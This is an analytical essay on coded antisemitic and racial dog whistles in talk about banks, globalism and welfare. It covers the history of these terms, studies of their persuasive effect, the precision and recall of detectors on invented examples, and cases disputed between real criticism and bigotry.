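# Can Language Models Recognize Coded Bigotry in Economic and Political Rhetoric?

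## What is a dog whistle, and which ones appear in talk about money and politics?

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most listeners and a second, often hostile, meaning for a few. The name comes from whistles that dogs can hear but people cannot. Politicians use such expressions to court prejudiced voters without alarming everyone else, and people on online forums use them to get hostile messages past moderators. Many are common words in economic arguments, such as *bankers*, *globalists*, *elites* and *welfare*. Most people who use these words intend only the ordinary meaning, so human readers have trouble telling when a word is coded. Language models, which researchers now use to separate hateful text from harmless text, have the same trouble.

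The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2016), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language*, traces the name to Richard Morin of the *Washington Post*, who wrote in 1988 that small changes in the wording of a poll question sometimes produced very different answers, as if respondents heard something the researchers did not. Over the following decades, the term came to mean deliberate manipulation, usually by politicians.

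### One sentence, two audiences

In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, complained of a "cosmopolitan elite" that looked down on national feeling and religious faith, and said "It's time we ended the cosmopolitan experiment". Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, use the passage to show how a dog whistle works. Many listeners would take Hawley to be criticizing worldly, well-traveled people, but others would hear an attack on Jews, whom antisemites have long described as cosmopolitans with no loyalty to any country.

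Mendelsohn and colleagues adopt an account from the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, in which a speaker who uses a dog whistle conveys both the content of the sentence and a persona, meaning the social identity behind it. Listeners who know the hidden meaning, the in-group, pick up both and combine them to arrive at "Jewish". Listeners who don't know it, the out-group, pick up only the content, which they take literally. Their literal reading gives the speaker plausible deniability, the ability to say that only the ordinary meaning was intended. Hawley never said "Jewish", and we can't tell from the sentence what he had in mind.

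McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, uses a short dialogue to show why the denial is believable. If you call Angela Merkel a "kraut" and someone asks what you have against Germans, you cannot coherently say you have nothing against them, because contempt is part of the word's meaning. If you remark that a friend is on welfare and someone asks what you have against social programs, the same answer makes sense. The hostile meaning of *welfare* is therefore not part of its definition. It does not follow from the plain content either, because *assistance to the poor* refers to much the same thing as *welfare*, and *downtown neighborhoods* to much the same places as *inner city*, but neither substitute works as a dog whistle. The coded meaning belongs to a particular wording because of who has used it and how.

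McCready states the listener's side of this as a piece of probability:

P(persona | message) ∝ P(persona) × P(message | persona)

The chance you assign to a speaker having a given identity after hearing a message depends on how likely you thought that identity was beforehand and how often you believe such people use that message compared with other people. As a made-up example, two listeners both start with a 10 percent suspicion that a speaker is an antisemite. One has never noticed any pattern in who says *cosmopolitan elite*, and stays at 10 percent. The other believes that antisemites use the phrase ten times as often as everyone else, and moves to about 53 percent. In McCready's model, the speaker adds up the approval and disapproval of the whole audience, so a dog whistle benefits the speaker when those who recognize the persona mostly like it and those who would dislike it notice nothing.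 The risk is that a hostile journalist who has learned the pattern, and starts with the same suspicion, also moves to about 53 percent.

Henderson and McCready divide dog whistles into two types. Type I terms signal only the speaker's identity. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most of the country heard a bland compliment, but evangelical Christians recognized a phrase they use about Christ and took Bush for one of their own. Type II terms also change the message. In 2014, Representative Paul Ryan lamented a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", with generations of men not working, and part of the audience heard a claim about Black men specifically.

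The types are not always easy to tell apart. Saul found that some American Christians heard "the power of Christ" in Bush's sentence, which would make it Type II, while others considered that reading heretical. Type I terms also produce false alarms. When Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, criticized agencies tied to "big pharma", people across the internet accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said she thought vaccines worked. They inferred her opposition from the phrase, which is common among opponents of vaccination.

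### Three families of terms

Dog whistles in arguments about money and government fall roughly into three groups, and the table gives typical examples of each.

| Family | Term | Ordinary use | Coded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic, economic | International bankers | Banks that lend across borders | A Jewish clique that runs the world's money |
| | Rothschild | A banking family | Greedy, scheming Jews in general |
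| | Soros | The investor and donor George Soros | Jews as hidden paymasters of politics |
| | Globalist | A supporter of worldwide economic integration | A Jew, disloyal to the nation |
| Racial | Welfare queen | Someone who cheats the benefit system | A lazy Black woman living off white taxpayers |
| | Inner city | The central districts of a city | Black neighborhoods, seen as idle and criminal |
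| Conspiratorial | New World Order | A new arrangement of relations between states | A secret, often Jewish, world government |
| | Cultural Marxism | Marxist study of culture | A plot, often a Jewish one, to destroy Western society |

**Bankers and globalists.** The oldest source of these dog whistles is medieval. The Church restricted lending at interest by Christians and many rulers shut Jews out of other trades, so some Jews became moneylenders, and debtors resented them. The Forward's *Is saying that Jews are wealthy and powerful really a compliment?* lists those moneylenders among the roots of today's conspiracy theories about Jewish wealth. The Rothschild legend came later. According to the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy group, a French antisemite named Georges Dairnvaell published a pamphlet in the mid-19th century under the pen name "Satan". It alleged that Nathan Rothschild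 had watched the Battle of Waterloo, hurried back to London before the news arrived and made 20 million francs on the stock exchange. Rothschild was not at the battle and made no such profit. The Nazis nevertheless made a film of the story in 1940, and Louis Farrakhan, leader of the Nation of Islam, later gave a speech called "The Conspiracy of the International Bankers" that included a false claim about Rothschild banks and the Federal Reserve.

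*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* gathered these ideas into one text. It first appeared in a St. Petersburg newspaper in 1903 as the supposed minutes of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to control politics, financial markets and the press. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *An Antisemitic Conspiracy*, the London *Times* showed in 1921 that the forger had copied much of it from an 1864 French political satire that does not mention Jews.

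By then the car maker Henry Ford had brought the forgery into American argument about banks and business. In May 1920 his weekly newspaper, *The Dearborn Independent*, began a series called "The International Jew". It claimed that Jews made up 3 percent of the population but had gained "control" by secretly manipulating governments and markets. The resulting book sold more than 500,000 copies, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Antisemitism and Henry Ford’s “The International Jew”*. The newspaper's favorite targets included Jacob Schiff and the other partners of the investment bank Kuhn Loeb, according to Mother Jones' *Henry Ford Perfected the Mass Production of Cars—and Antisemitism* (2023). Ford's writers attacked these financiers for being Jewish rather than criticizing their loans on the merits.

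Some modern terms repeat old accusations against Jews without using the word "Jew". Stalin's police arrested and tortured Jews as "rootless cosmopolitans", and AJC and USCCB's *Translate Hate* (2024), a glossary with commentary by American Catholic bishops, treats *cosmopolitan elite* as a modern form of that label. Hitler spoke of Jews as "international elements" who do business everywhere, and AJC links *globalist* to that idea. One post in AJC's entry called the journalist Jake Tapper "half Globalist", which makes sense only as a remark about his ancestry, not his views on free trade.

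**Welfare and the inner city.** The racial terms have a later and better documented origin. After the civil rights movement, open racism began to lose American politicians votes, and Republican campaigns turned to coded appeals to win over white Southerners, who had traditionally voted Democratic. Historians call this the Southern Strategy. In an interview that Saul quotes, the Republican strategist Lee Atwater said that slurs backfired by 1968, so politicians spoke of forced busing and states' rights, and later of tax cuts and other "totally economic things" that happened to hurt Black people more than white people. Ronald Reagan told stories of Cadillac-driving "welfare queens", but always denied racism and stressed that he had never mentioned race. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) opens with a passage about these stories by the legal scholar Ian Haney-López.

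Mendelsohn and colleagues counted racial dog whistles in speeches in the US Congress from 1920 to 2020. The share of speeches containing one began to climb around the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, kept rising until the 1990s and has stayed high since. The timing fits the history, but the count is rough because they matched strings of letters without separating coded from ordinary uses. A senator's mention of *property rights* in a speech about zoning would count as a dog whistle.

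A phrase can also work as a dog whistle when the speaker doesn't intend a coded message. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, praised states' rights mainly because he distrusted federal power, and he had been a founding member of Arizona's branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. His campaign staff replayed the speeches in the South, where segregationists used *states' rights* as a slogan. Saul calls these replays unintentional dog whistles.

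**World government and Cultural Marxism.** Terms in the third family name a plot without clearly identifying who is behind it. George H. W. Bush used "new world order" in 1990 for the cooperation between states that he hoped would follow the Cold War. In the conspiracy theory, a cabal of leaders is building a totalitarian world regime, and in the antisemitic version, according to AJC's *New World Order*, Jews control its economy, media and politics. *Cultural Marxism* is a scholarly label for Marxist work on culture, but it is also the name of an alleged scheme to destroy Western society from within, attributed to the Frankfurt School, a circle of mostly Jewish German thinkers who fled the Nazis. Many people who repeat either theory are not thinking of Jews. Mendelsohn and colleagues class *New World Order* as an antisemitic concept that neither names nor describes Jewish people, so a reader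 cannot decode it by substituting "Jewish", as one can with *cosmopolitan*.

### Does the code change anyone's mind?

The in-group does not always notice a racial dog whistle. Saul's *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) separates overt codes, which insiders knowingly decode, from covert effects, which work on listeners who do not notice them. The number 88, neo-Nazi shorthand for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, is an overt code. Her main example of a covert effect is a 1988 television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed rape and assault while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison. The advertisement showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that exposure to it made racially resentful voters more likely to support George H. W. Bush, and that this effect weakened after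 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Haney-López, quoted in Demos' *How Trump Both Stokes and Obscures His Supporters’ Racial Resentment*, argues that the point of racial code is to let its intended audience deny to themselves that race is what agitates them.

Experiments give this some support. In a 2005 study that Saul describes, Hurwitz and Peffley asked people whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programs. For a random half of the sample, the question read "violent inner city criminals". Respondents' racial attitudes predicted their answers only when the words "inner city" were included.

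The sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer ran a harder test in 2019, on welfare. As Brown University (2019) reports, they first measured the racial resentment of more than 800 white Americans, using agreement with statements such as the claim that Black people would be as well off as whites if they only tried harder. About two weeks later they divided the subjects into three groups and gave each a short political statement with no named source:

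- Ronald Reagan on welfare, "inner cities", absent fathers and poverty (the coded message)
- the American Freedom Party on food stamps, in openly racist terms
- Senator James Inhofe on "global warming alarmists" (the control)

All the subjects then gave their opinions of welfare. If the dog-whistle theory is right, Reagan's text should increase the influence of racial resentment on those opinions, but the openly racist text should not, because readers would recoil from it.

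Reagan's text turned some readers against welfare. The largest shift relative to the control group was among self-described liberals who scored high on racial resentment. Conservatives, who already viewed welfare less favorably, did not shift. The openly racist statement also made the resentful liberals less favorable to welfare, but to a smaller degree. Wetts and Willer then repeated the test with gun laws instead of welfare programs, and racially resentful liberals became more likely to favor restrictions on gun ownership after reading the coded version.

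Wetts wrote on the news site TPM that she and Willer had not predicted these results and that others should study them further. Racially resentful liberals make up about 3 percent of the population, so a sample of some 800 probably contained few of them. Wetts also suggested that conservatives may have been unmoved only because they had already heard such messages. Readers overwhelmingly agreed that the openly racist text was offensive, yet some of them shifted their views anyway, which the older theory does not easily explain. Anspach (2021), in *Trumping the Equality Norm*, likewise concludes that the norm against explicit racism weakened in the Trump era. If so, speakers have less need for coded language than they did in 1988.

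Attacks on the rich do not seem to work the same way by themselves. In *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang found that economic nationalism, which morally criticized countries competing for American jobs, raised hostility toward those countries, while populist language about the economy had no comparable effect. They argue that anti-elite talk spills over into hostility toward minorities because public debate often combines it with ethnic nationalism.

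### Why software finds it hard

A filter can catch slurs by matching strings, because a slur is hostile nearly wherever it occurs. But the word *globalist* can appear in both an economics lecture and a neo-Nazi chat room. Kruk and colleagues give the example of *soy*, which usually refers to the bean but sometimes mocks liberal men as effeminate, so a filter must either block harmless posts about cooking or miss the insult.

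Much of the evidence also lies outside the sentence, in who is speaking and to whom, and a model is often given only the sentence. People struggle even when they know who is speaking. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn tweeted support for an artist whose mural, which featured hook-nosed bankers, was about to be removed. Saul at first thought that Corbyn must have seen the antisemitism. But many of her British friends did not see it even when she pointed it out, and she ended up unsure whether he had.

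Dog whistles change over time because they become less useful as the out-group learns them, which gives their users a reason to replace them. Some opponents of vaccination now write about vaccines with carrot, cake and pizza emojis to get past moderators. Exposure can also reverse what a term indicates about the speaker's politics. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton in 1988 were extremely conservative, but that the average speaker who mentioned him soon became more liberal. Horton's name no longer worked as a dog whistle once critics had exposed the advertisement about him as racist. Lists such as Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary of 340 dog whistles therefore need constant updating, and researchers outside an in-group may not know that a term exists.

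### Scoring a detector on ten sentences

Researchers evaluate detectors with a few standard metrics. Kruk and colleagues gave models a dog whistle, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the word, and asked which sentences used it as code. For example, a set for *globalist* might contain four coded uses and six ordinary ones, and a detector might flag five of the ten sentences.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
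|---|---|---|
| Coded use (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary use (6) | 2 | 4 |

The two ordinary sentences that the detector flagged are false positives: harmless texts treated as hateful. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of coded texts that the detector caught, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower figure:

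F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

A detector that flagged all ten sentences would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of only 0.57.

The base rate is the share of all the texts examined that are coded, 40 percent in this set. Test sets tend to have high base rates because researchers need enough positive cases to measure anything; one of the sets that Kruk and colleagues built is half dog whistles and half harmless text. Base rates tend to be lower in real conversation. Suppose the same detector is run on 10,000 posts containing *globalist*, of which 1 percent are coded. It still catches three quarters of the coded posts, 75 out of 100, and still wrongly flags a third of the ordinary ones, which is now 3,300 out of 9,900. Recall has not changed, but precision has dropped from 60 percent to about 2 percent, or 44 harmless posts flagged for every antisemitic one.

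## What separates a coded attack from real criticism of banks, trade or welfare?

The scores in the ten-sentence example depend on someone having decided beforehand which four uses of *globalist* were coded. Slurs are easy to label, but scholars and politicians have argued for generations over which remarks about bankers, trade deals or welfare are coded attacks, and anyone who labels such sentences for a detector has to take a side.

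### What the definitions cover

The most widely adopted definition of antisemitism comes from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. IHRA (2016) defines it as "a certain perception of Jews" that may take the form of hatred, and gives eleven examples. One is making false or stereotyped claims about "the power of Jews as collective", such as the myth that Jews control the economy. Another is blaming Jews as a people for what a single Jewish person did, which would cover holding "the Jews" responsible for one financier's fraud. IHRA says to take "the overall context" into account but doesn't explain how, and none of its examples mentions code words.

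Scholars who found the IHRA definition of antisemitism unclear published an alternative, *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021), with 210 initial signatories. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and goes into more detail about money. Its examples include the beliefs that Jews own the banks, that a "hidden hand" steers governments for the benefit of Jews and that all Jews are wealthy or stingy. It also states that antisemitism can be coded. For example, "The Rothschilds control the world" is a claim about Jewish power over banks, although it does not contain the word "Jew". According to the declaration, recognizing such statements takes context and judgment, and context can include the speaker's intention and pattern of speech over time.

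The Nexus Project, an American group, concentrates on how antisemitism relates to Israel. Its *Nexus Document* mentions finance mainly in an item about people who portray Israel as part of a Jewish conspiracy to control the media, the economy or governments. Its *Nexus Campus Guide* (2024) has a broader screening question about whether a statement promotes stereotypes such as Jewish control of governments, media or banks. That question helps only a reader who already knows that the statement is about Jews, and people dispute whether *international bankers* refers to Jews.

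Supporters of the three texts disagree mostly about Israel. Under all three, "Jewish bankers control the Federal Reserve" is antisemitic and "The Federal Reserve raised rates too fast" is not. For statements between these two, the only advice is to use judgment, which makes the texts difficult to apply. *Why the Flawed 'Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism' Risks Setting Back Efforts* (The Algemeiner, 2021) argues that it is hard to imagine a football stadium's safety officer, or a complaints handler at the British broadcasting regulator, using the declaration to settle a case. People who label thousands of comments have the same problem.

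### Rules for people who label comments

*Decoding Antisemitism* (Becker, Troschke and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules that a team at the Technical University of Berlin used to classify more than 130,000 comments under British, German and French news stories. The rules start from IHRA's definition of antisemitism and break it down into 46 concepts with worked examples.

Annotators mark a comment as *greed* if it makes a general claim that Jews or Israelis act mainly out of an immoral love of money. The related category *exploitation* covers claims that Jews cheat others or live off their work. The comment "Another Jewish rip-off", for example, presents one bad deal as typical of Jews. For *identification with capitalism*, annotators distinguish people who profit within the system from people supposedly behind it. A comment can say that a Jewish investor made a fortune from a crisis,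 but a claim that Jews designed the economy to produce such crises counts as antisemitic.

The difference often depends on context. One reader wrote "Business, always business !!!" under a report that Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, was trying to mediate between Russia and Ukraine. The annotators marked the comment as antisemitic because the report mentioned no business deal, so the reader must have supplied the profit motive. The same words under a story about an arms sale would be ordinary cynicism. The annotators accepted a remark that George Soros "wanted more and more" when he worked as an investment banker, because it tied the greed to a job and a period of his life.

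They handled four comments about capitalism as follows.

| Comment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Those (((capitalists))) running the world" | Antisemitic | Far-right forums put triple brackets around the names of Jews |
| Capitalism is a plot by "you know who", with the hashtag #Rothschilds | Antisemitic | The hashtag supplies the name that the sentence leaves out |
| An "international cabal" forces capitalism on everyone else | Not antisemitic without more context | No Jew appears in it, and *cabal* is a common word for any small powerful group |
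| A revolution should get rid of Soros, Rothschild, Gates, Yellen and Rockefeller | Not antisemitic without more context | Two of the five are not Jewish, and the others have held real financial or political power |

The last decision fits poorly with the team's rule that names such as Soros and Rothschild work as shortcuts for Jewish elites. A strict annotator could flag the list of five on that ground alone. Becker and colleagues are more consistent about vague terms. They treat *globalists*, *cosmopolitan elite* and *New World Order* as frequent codes but don't count them as antisemitic when the context is ambiguous.

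### Does it matter what the speaker meant?

Becker and colleagues have annotators judge whether a comment conveys an antisemitic idea, without considering what its writer intended or deciding whether the writer is an antisemite. They leave out intention partly because most commenters are anonymous and researchers cannot ethically investigate who they are. The team also argues that antisemitic ideas have circulated in Europe for so long that people repeat them without hostility, or without noticing. The Jerusalem Declaration, however, counts intention as part of the context.

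Dog whistles let speakers deny that they intended the coded meaning, so it matters a great deal whether a coded attack is defined by the speaker's intention. If it is, a speaker who says "I only meant bankers" has a defense that nobody can disprove. If intention is irrelevant, that defense fails even when it is true, and a person who never learned the code gets the same label as one who uses it on purpose.

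A reasonable compromise is to judge sentences by their meaning and people by their intentions. It works well for "The Rothschilds control the world", which is a false claim about a Jewish family whoever repeats it. It works less well for *international bankers*, which can mean actual bankers or be code for Jews. A reader usually has to guess which meaning the speaker had in mind, so judging the sentence still depends on the speaker's intention.

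### Can a theory of capitalism have an antisemitic form?

So far every rule has required some link to Jews, however indirect. Some left-wing theorists, most of them German, argue that a way of explaining the economy can resemble antisemitism even when nobody is thinking about Jews. They call this structural antisemitism and take much of the idea from *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism* (1980) by the Marxist historian Moishe Postone.

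Postone was puzzled that the Nazis raged against finance but admired factories and machines, and that they blamed Jews for communism as well as capitalism. One Nazi poster showed an honest German worker caught between a fat British plutocrat and a brutal Soviet commissar, both puppets, with a Jew holding the strings. An association of Jews with money could not alone explain why the Nazis blamed them for communism, and a rebellion against modern life could not explain why the Nazis admired industry.

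Postone's explanation begins with Marx's account of the commodity. A loaf of bread has a use, because people can eat it, and a value, which lets its owner exchange it for other things. The bread is visible, but its value becomes visible only as money. People therefore come to regard the bread, the oven and the baker's work as natural and wholesome, and only money as capitalist. On a larger scale, they see the factory as honest production and the bank as a parasite. Marx would say that the factory owner and the banker belong to one system and both seek profit.

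Some opponents of capitalism attack interest, speculation and finance but leave industry and wage labor alone. Postone calls this "foreshortened" anti-capitalism, and the usual term in the German debate is "truncated critique." He observes that antisemites describe Jewish power as abstract, intangible, universal and mobile, just as Marx described value. Jews were also an available target in nineteenth-century Europe. Christians had linked them with money for centuries, and they had recently gained citizenship and entered the growing professions, while many of their neighbors still refused to see them as real Germans or Frenchmen. People who felt at the mercy of an impersonal system could tell themselves that Jews ruled them and attack Jews instead, which in Postone's account left capitalism itself unharmed.

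Postone was writing about Nazis, who named Jews constantly, but others have applied his argument to people who don't. Ullrich (2022) discusses the work of Thomas Haury, who found "structural affinities" between antisemitism and some left-wing views of the world, which make it easy to turn one into the other. *Antisemitism and the (modern) critique of capitalism* makes the stronger claim that anyone who pictures speculators as an enemy within, set on wrecking an otherwise healthy and hardworking nation, is using the structure of modern antisemitism. Its example is Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister of Malaysia, who blamed outsiders for his country's economic troubles. He is a poor test of the theory because he also told a summit of Muslim leaders in October 2003 that Jews ruled the world by proxy, so readers don't need to analyze the structure of his remarks about speculators to know whom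 he meant.

Some people do slide from criticizing the rich to blaming Jews, as the theory predicts. During the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011, whose slogan set the richest 1 percent against everyone else, the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke released a video called "Occupy Zionist Wall Street" and urged readers of a white supremacist forum to seize the opportunity. Someone at the University of Winnipeg wrote on a wall that the 1 percent was "99% Jewish". *Does anti-capitalism mask anti-Semitism?* (Harman, 2019) reports both cases and accepts that a partial critique of capitalism leaves room for antisemitism. It recommends a more thorough critique that covers employers and landlords as well as speculators.

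### The case against structural antisemitism

Harman was responding to a political use of the idea. In 2019 John McTernan, a former aide to Tony Blair, wrote in the *Financial Times* that antisemitism and talk of the 1 percent share the theme of a small group of very rich people manipulating everyone else, and that anti-capitalism therefore "masks and normalises" antisemitism. The Labour MP Siobhain McDonagh then said on BBC radio that anti-capitalist politics were at the root of antisemitism. When asked whether an anti-capitalist had to be antisemitic, she said yes.

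Critics on the left replied that this brands ordinary class politics as bigotry. Socialists who want to tax the richest 1 percent are describing a real distribution of wealth. Rosenberg, in *The anti-anti-semitism that actually promotes Jew-hating*, added that McDonagh's argument makes sense only if Jews are rich capitalists, which is itself the stereotype. Harman makes the same point and cites the Jewish Labour Bund, a socialist movement with tens of thousands of Jewish members in the Russian Empire. According to The Left Berlin's *Help, Anti-Deutsche Keep Quoting Adorno at Me* (2024), people in Germany now use such theories of antisemitism to attack the left.

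The idea also drops the requirement that anyone target Jews. The Jerusalem Declaration requires hostility to "Jews as Jews", and even IHRA's looser wording requires a perception of Jews. A protester who blames hedge funds for high rents without thinking of Jews meets neither condition.

Postone shows that antisemites' picture of Jewish power resembles Marx's description of value, but the resemblance does not prove that one produced the other. His argument also leaves out antisemitic stereotypes that have nothing to do with finance. Weekly Worker's *Abstraction and obfuscation* reports that the critic Michael Sommer objected that Postone's followers see only the antisemitic figure of the clever, civilized swindler and forget the dirty carrier of disease and the sexual predator.

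Coded attacks are also harder to tell from real criticism if the elements of antisemitism are innate to capitalist society, as Postone and others in the tradition described in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Antisemitism* hold. Nearly everyone who grows up in such a society would then have picked them up, so we would learn little about a speaker by finding them in a speech.

Sometimes a few financiers really are to blame. Starting in 2012, regulators fined several large banks because their traders had rigged Libor, an interest rate used to set payments on trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. People who said that a small group of bankers was secretly manipulating the market were right, even if a theorist might object to the form of their complaint.

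In *Antisemitismuskritik*, Urban gives the most defensible version of "structural antisemitism". Urban uses the term for thinking that is *compatible* with antisemitic stories, such as the division between good productive capital and bad finance capital, and adds that such thinking cannot by itself justify an accusation of antisemitism. On this reading, the term describes a risk. A moderator might reasonably watch a forum where people talk this way, but would have no grounds for removing a particular post on that basis alone.

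### The same complaint from the right

Conservatives who oppose trade deals, global institutions or welfare spending object to being read as bigots. Donald Trump's presidential campaign ended in November 2016 with a television advertisement in which he condemned trade deals, illegal immigration and a "global power structure" that he said had robbed American workers. The advertisement showed George Soros, Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen and Goldman Sachs head Lloyd Blankfein, who are all Jewish. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, criticized it for touching on old antisemitic themes. Jason Greenblatt, a Trump adviser, called the charge false and said Trump had been consistently pro-Jewish and pro-Israel.

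Trump's defenders had a point about two of the three. Anyone attacking monetary policy in 2016 would mention Yellen, and left-wing critics had been attacking Goldman Sachs for years. Soros is harder to explain, since he held no office and made no trade policy, although he gave large sums to Democrats. The advertisement's critics noticed that all three were Jewish, while most of the people in charge of American banks and trade policy were not. The campaign could have shown thousands of other people, but it showed these three together while talking about a global power structure. That choice is some evidence of a coded attack, but it is weak because the sample is only three people.

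Opponents of global institutions also have a vocabulary problem. *Globalist* fairly describes someone who wants the World Trade Organization to have more power, and there is no other common word for such a person. Critics who give up the word because antisemites use it too lose a way to state their position.

There is no equivalent of the definitions of antisemitism for judging criticism of welfare. American researchers usually rely on the racial resentment scale, which Wetts and Willer used in their experiment, but conservatives object that it confuses prejudice with principle. A person who believes that everyone should get ahead by hard work may agree that Black people should try harder, and would say the same about white people. In 2005, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy tested this objection by asking 760 white residents of New York State about a college scholarship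 program, varying the race and class of the students it would help. Among liberals, resentment predicted opposition to scholarships for Black students but not for white ones, which looks like prejudice. Among conservatives, it predicted opposition whatever the students' race, which looks more like a general dislike of such programs.

So people can hold the same opinion about welfare for different reasons. This may also help explain why Reagan's coded text changed the views of resentful liberals but not those of conservatives.

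### Three disputed cases

By the early 1890s, American crop prices had been falling for years while farmers' debts stayed the same. Many farmers blamed the gold standard, which limited the supply of money. Their People's Party, also known as the Populists, met in Omaha in 1892 and demanded the free coinage of silver, a graduated income tax and government ownership of the railroads. Its platform also declared that "a vast conspiracy against mankind has been organized on two continents". The platform didn't mention Jews, but some allies of the cause did. William H. Harvey, the silver movement's best-selling pamphleteer, wrote a novel in which a London banker called Baron Rothe, an obvious stand-in for a Rothschild, plots to ruin the United States by ending the coinage of silver.

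In *The Age of Reform* (1955), the historian Richard Hofstadter argued that the Populist tradition had activated most of modern popular antisemitism in the United States, though he added that this antisemitism was confined to words and never became a program. Walter Nugent disagreed in *The Tolerant Populists* (1963), a study of Kansas that found the Populists there no more hostile to Jews and immigrants than their opponents were, and often friendlier. William Jennings Bryan, who ran for president in 1896 with Populist support, told Jewish Democrats in Chicago that he was attacking greed rather than a race, and that he opposed J. P. Morgan's financial policy as much as the Rothschilds'.

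The historians were partly talking about different texts. Harvey's villain is a Jewish banker because the story draws on the Rothschild legend, and Bryan's answer does not clear the novel of antisemitism. The Omaha demands are ordinary economic policy, and Congress later enacted one of them, an income tax. The line about a conspiracy falls between the two, because it has the structure that worries theorists of structural antisemitism, but the platform never gives the conspirators an ethnicity.

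In 2012, Jeremy Corbyn defended an east London mural by the American artist Kalen Ockerman, known as Mear One. It showed elderly men playing a board game on the backs of crouching, dark-skinned people. Becker and colleagues describe it as a picture of a bankers' conspiracy strikingly close to antisemitic imagery. Ockerman said the mural was about class and the bankers were a mixture of Jews and white Anglos. He also complained online that older Jewish residents disliked seeing their "beloved" Rothschilds and Warburgs portrayed as demons.

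A picture only about class would not need hooked noses. They make sense as part of a tradition of drawing Jews, and the artist's own remark removes much of the remaining doubt. What Corbyn saw in the mural is a separate question. His message compared its removal to the destruction of a Diego Rivera fresco that included a portrait of Lenin, which suggests he was thinking about censorship. In 2018 he said he regretted not looking more closely and called the contents antisemitic. A reader can accept that he missed the antisemitism in 2012 and still conclude that the mural was antisemitic at the time.

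Critics of Josh Hawley's phrase "cosmopolitan elite" pointed to the history of the word "cosmopolitan" and to the people he quoted, who included the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the historian Leo Marx, both Jewish. Hawley also said that members of this elite lived in the United States but gave their first loyalty to the world, which is close to an old accusation against Jews. He replied that the "liberal language police" had lost their minds and pointed to his support for Israel and the Jewish people.

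Hawley's reply that he supports Israel is weaker than the defense he could have made, since people can admire the country and still believe that Jews run the banks. The speech itself is better evidence. In it, Hawley described a set of policies that he opposed, including freer movement of capital, more immigration and trade on almost any terms. *Cosmopolitan* is the standard term in political theory for the view that people owe loyalty to humanity as a whole, and Nussbaum wrote one of its best-known defenses, so almost any attack on it would mention her. Every sentence makes sense without being read as a reference to Jews. An antisemite in the audience would still have heard something familiar, as segregationists did in Goldwater's speeches, but the text doesn't show that Hawley intended it.

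### Four tests and four sentences about the Federal Reserve

These cases turned on a few questions that a reader can ask about any remark of the kind.

- **Policy.** Does the speaker name a decision and the people who made it, or only a hidden group?
- **Evidence.** Could somebody check the claim, or does the speaker treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well the group hides?
- **Ethnic reading.** Does taking the target to be Jewish, or Black, explain something that is otherwise odd, such as the noses in the mural?
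- **Record.** What else has the speaker said?

The Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, is a good test case because economists routinely criticize it and conspiracy theorists have done so since its founding in 1913. The four sentences in the table are invented examples.

| Sentence | Policy | Evidence | Ethnic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero for too long in 2021, and workers paid for it in higher prices." | Named | Anyone can check the rates and argue about the effect | Adds nothing |
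| "The Federal Reserve works for Wall Street: in 2008 it rescued the banks and let homeowners sink." | Named | Partly true, and exaggerated | Adds nothing |
| "A handful of international bankers runs the Federal Reserve and keeps Americans in debt." | None | Nobody could check it without names | Fits, but so does the ordinary reading |
| "The Rothschilds own the Federal Reserve and start a war whenever a president defies them." | None | False | Explains why this family appears at all |

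The complaint about interest rates and the claim about the Rothschilds are easy to classify. The bailout sentence is unfair, since Congress and the Treasury arranged much of the rescue, but that doesn't make it coded bigotry. In a guideline about Israel, the Jerusalem Declaration likewise states that the line between antisemitic and other speech differs from the line between unreasonable and reasonable speech.

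The tests fail on the sentence about international bankers, and detectors most need help with sentences of this kind. A farmer in 1892, a libertarian who wants to abolish the central bank and a neo-Nazi could all have written it. The Berlin annotators would probably treat it like the "international cabal" and ask for more context. The speaker's record would often show what was meant, but a moderator with a single anonymous post has no such record.

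Even a full record of an author's posts can mislead. If a known neo-Nazi posts the complaint about interest rates, his followers may agree with it, but it is still a standard criticism of monetary policy that many economists share. Anyone who marks it as antisemitic because of who posted it is labeling the author rather than the sentence, and a model trained on such labels may learn to flag criticism of interest rates as antisemitic.

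The evidence test works less well when the secret was real. In November 1910, Senator Nelson Aldrich and a few bankers traveled to Jekyll Island, Georgia, under the pretense of a duck hunt and drafted a plan for a central bank that influenced the design of the Federal Reserve. One of the bankers was Paul Warburg, a Jewish partner in Kuhn Loeb, a firm that Henry Ford's newspaper often attacked. The participants kept the meeting secret for years. It is therefore true that bankers secretly helped to design the Federal Reserve, but an antisemite can tell the same story and name only Warburg.

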